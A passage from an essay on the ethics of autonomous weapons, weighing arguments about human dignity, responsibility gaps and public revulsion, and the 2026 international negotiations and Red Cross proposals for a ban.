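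That is a good answer about casualties, but it does not show that a person chose the victim. How much a person chose depends on the weapon's instructions. If a commander programs a torpedo to sink any submarine in a patch of empty sea, she has effectively decided about everyone who will die, because learning their names would not change her decision. If she programs a drone to attack anyone in a city who behaves like an insurgent, the software's training determines what "like an insurgent" means, and she may be surprised by whom it kills. Sparrow reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons that leave some uncertainty about whom they will attack, and why, even when they work perfectly. Heller's reply is therefore most convincing for weapons that Sparrow would hardly call autonomous.

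Skerker and colleagues point out a difficulty in Sparrow's argument. If the machine is not a moral agent, it is hard to see how it could break the link between the commander and the victim, but if it is a moral agent, it can recognise the victim's humanity itself. Sparrow suggests that a machine might have just enough agency to interrupt the commander's intention without being able to show respect. The drone in the city may be such a machine, though the torpedo is not.

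### When a victim might prefer a machine

MacIntosh describes cases in which he thinks people would want a machine to do the killing. In one, Islamic State fighters are about to overrun your village and your only defence is an automatic sentry. In another, they are about to capture you, and you can choose between a quick death from a machine and a slow beheading. He suggests that a human killer can make death worse, because the victim knows that the killer could show pity and won't. Being killed by a machine is more like dying in a natural disaster, because there is nobody to plead with and no look of contempt. He accepts that someone who wanted to die might prefer a loving spouse to a euthanasia machine.

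The village case shows what the defenders would want, but the dignity objection is about how the attackers are treated. The beheading case varies how quickly the person dies as well as whether a machine or a person does the killing. A fairer test would compare being shot by a robot with being shot with the same bullet by a soldier who feels nothing about you. Many people might have no preference, and even indifference would count against the idea that the robot does them a special wrong.

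MacIntosh's stronger argument is that something can be bad in itself and still be the right thing to do, as when someone grabs a hot doorknob to escape a fire. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 60 civilians in a campaign and machines 40. Anyone who rejects the machines for the sake of enemy soldiers' dignity has to justify the 20 extra deaths to the civilians' families. Heller makes this complaint against Leveringhaus and others, but it is unfair to Leveringhaus, who accepts that a large enough reduction in casualties could justify using machines.

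Sparrow replies that an army cannot excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that others kill three. He is right about blame, but a commander who has to use one force or the other still has good reason to choose the one that kills two. Sparrow also discounts the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by their own army, because a choice between two threats is not meaningful consent. Their preference doesn't make the strikes just, but it matters if they must face one of the two threats.

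### Who is responsible for a wrongful killing?

Sparrow argued in 2007, as Skerker and colleagues summarise, that nobody may wage war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He thought that highly autonomous weapons would leave a "responsibility gap", because it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. Using such weapons, he argued, would treat enemies like vermin. Heyns likewise argues that the right to life requires accountability.

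Leveringhaus gives four replies:

- Responsibility can also look forward. An army can make someone responsible for supervising a weapon, although this works best if that person can override it.
- On some theories, whether a killing is permissible depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, and not on the killer's state of mind.
- People who deploy an unpredictable weapon know that it may do something unforeseen, and they choose to impose that risk.
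- States can pay for the harm they cause. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage.

The third reply is the most important. Suppose tests show that a weapon wrongly attacks a civilian once in every 200 launches. No one can foresee which launch will go wrong, but an army that launches it 200 times has about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful attack (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), so its commanders cannot say they had no warning. MacIntosh agrees that a commander who relies on a highly unpredictable machine may be to blame, but would excuse one who reasonably judged the risk to be tiny compared with the moral gain.

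Some deaths are nobody's fault, as when a well-maintained army truck loses its brakes and hits a child. Autonomous weapons could make such deaths more common, and compensation will not satisfy a family who want someone to answer for what happened. Shared blame may be a bigger practical danger, because the commander can blame the manufacturer and the manufacturer can blame the people who labelled the training data. Certification would help by naming the responsible people beforehand.

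The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers the more radical idea that useful military robots should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. Responding to blame might help correct a robot's behaviour, as Arkin's guilt score was meant to, but a grieving family would probably not think the robot had answered for the death.

Skerker and colleagues do not see why it should matter that nobody could be blamed for a weapon's mistakes if the weapon never made any. The responsibility gap is therefore mainly an objection to weapons that make mistakes, and in practice all weapons do.

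### Is revulsion evidence?

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus worries that such statements rely on a "yuck factor", disgust in place of an argument. People can be disgusted by harmless things and unmoved by serious wrongs. Greene's warning about gut reactions to unfamiliar problems also applies, because autonomous weapons are among the least familiar moral problems.

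The public's gut reactions may deserve more trust than soldiers', because the main complaint about soldiers is that they are frightened, angry or exhausted and have only seconds to decide. Someone answering a survey at home is in none of these states and can take time to think. The evidence about combat stress is therefore no reason to dismiss that person's revulsion, although general doubts about intuition still apply. The advocates also rely on intuition. MacIntosh, for example, presents cases and asks readers what they would "surely" want.

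The best defence of the revulsion is Sparrow's argument from convention. If respect depends partly on shared understandings, the revulsion helps make the killing disrespectful, just as a shared understanding makes spitting on a grave an insult. It then matters much less whether the feeling came from evolution, films or careful thought.

But shared feelings can be unjust. Many white soldiers once thought it degrading to take orders from a Black officer, and their feeling did not make the orders disrespectful. Revulsion at killer robots can support a ban only if it withstands criticism. Conventions also change, so if people got used to autonomous weapons, this objection would disappear. Sparrow compares the campaign for a ban with the one against chemical weapons, and says that if it succeeds we will see it as having recognised truths that existed all along. That is hard to reconcile with an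 argument that depends on what people happen to think now.

The surveys are not conclusive either. In a global survey cited in Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022), opponents most often said that the weapons would "cross a moral line, because machines should not be allowed to kill". This mostly restates their opposition. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that names emphasising lethality are misleading, because an autonomous weapon need not be lethal. Researchers could test the revulsion by describing the same weapon in neutral terms and telling half the participants that it would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. If most people still objected, the surveys would be better evidence of a settled conviction.

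Revulsion can also be a reason to look for an argument, which is how Brady thinks emotions should work. Purves and colleagues, who think earlier philosophical arguments against autonomous weapons often lacked substance, offer their own in support of the common aversion. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* says the most promising argument is that sending non-conscious machines to attack conscious beings undermines norms that matter to us. But it concludes that this argument does not show that such attacks necessarily violate human dignity.

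### Where governments and the Red Cross stand

Guterres called for a ban again in July 2026. He had set the end of the year as the deadline for starting negotiations. The November talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to ABC News, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

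On 21 November the conference settled for a weaker agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028. Channel NewsAsia (2026) attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

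*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on the ICRC's blog, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Campaigners have made this case for years. Stop Killer Robots cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent for prohibiting weapons that use sensors to target people. In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) says that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely used the weapons, as with blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets.

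These precedents support acting early, but they do not show that killing by machine is wrong in itself. States banned anti-personnel mines because the mines kill indiscriminately, and blinding lasers because of the injury they cause. Neither objection would apply to the imaginary weapon that never hits a civilian and kills as quickly as a rifle.

A ban on targeting people would also still allow many deaths. An autonomous weapon could destroy a truck with twelve soldiers inside, but could not attack one of them after he climbed out. If a machine violates his dignity by killing him on the road, it seems to do so by killing him in the truck too. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports the ban but says it is not enough by itself. Leveringhaus goes further, arguing that the deaths autonomous weapons cause as a side effect are more troubling than the ones they are programmed to cause. The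 best reason to treat people and vehicles differently is practical, since software recognises tanks more reliably than fighters without uniforms.
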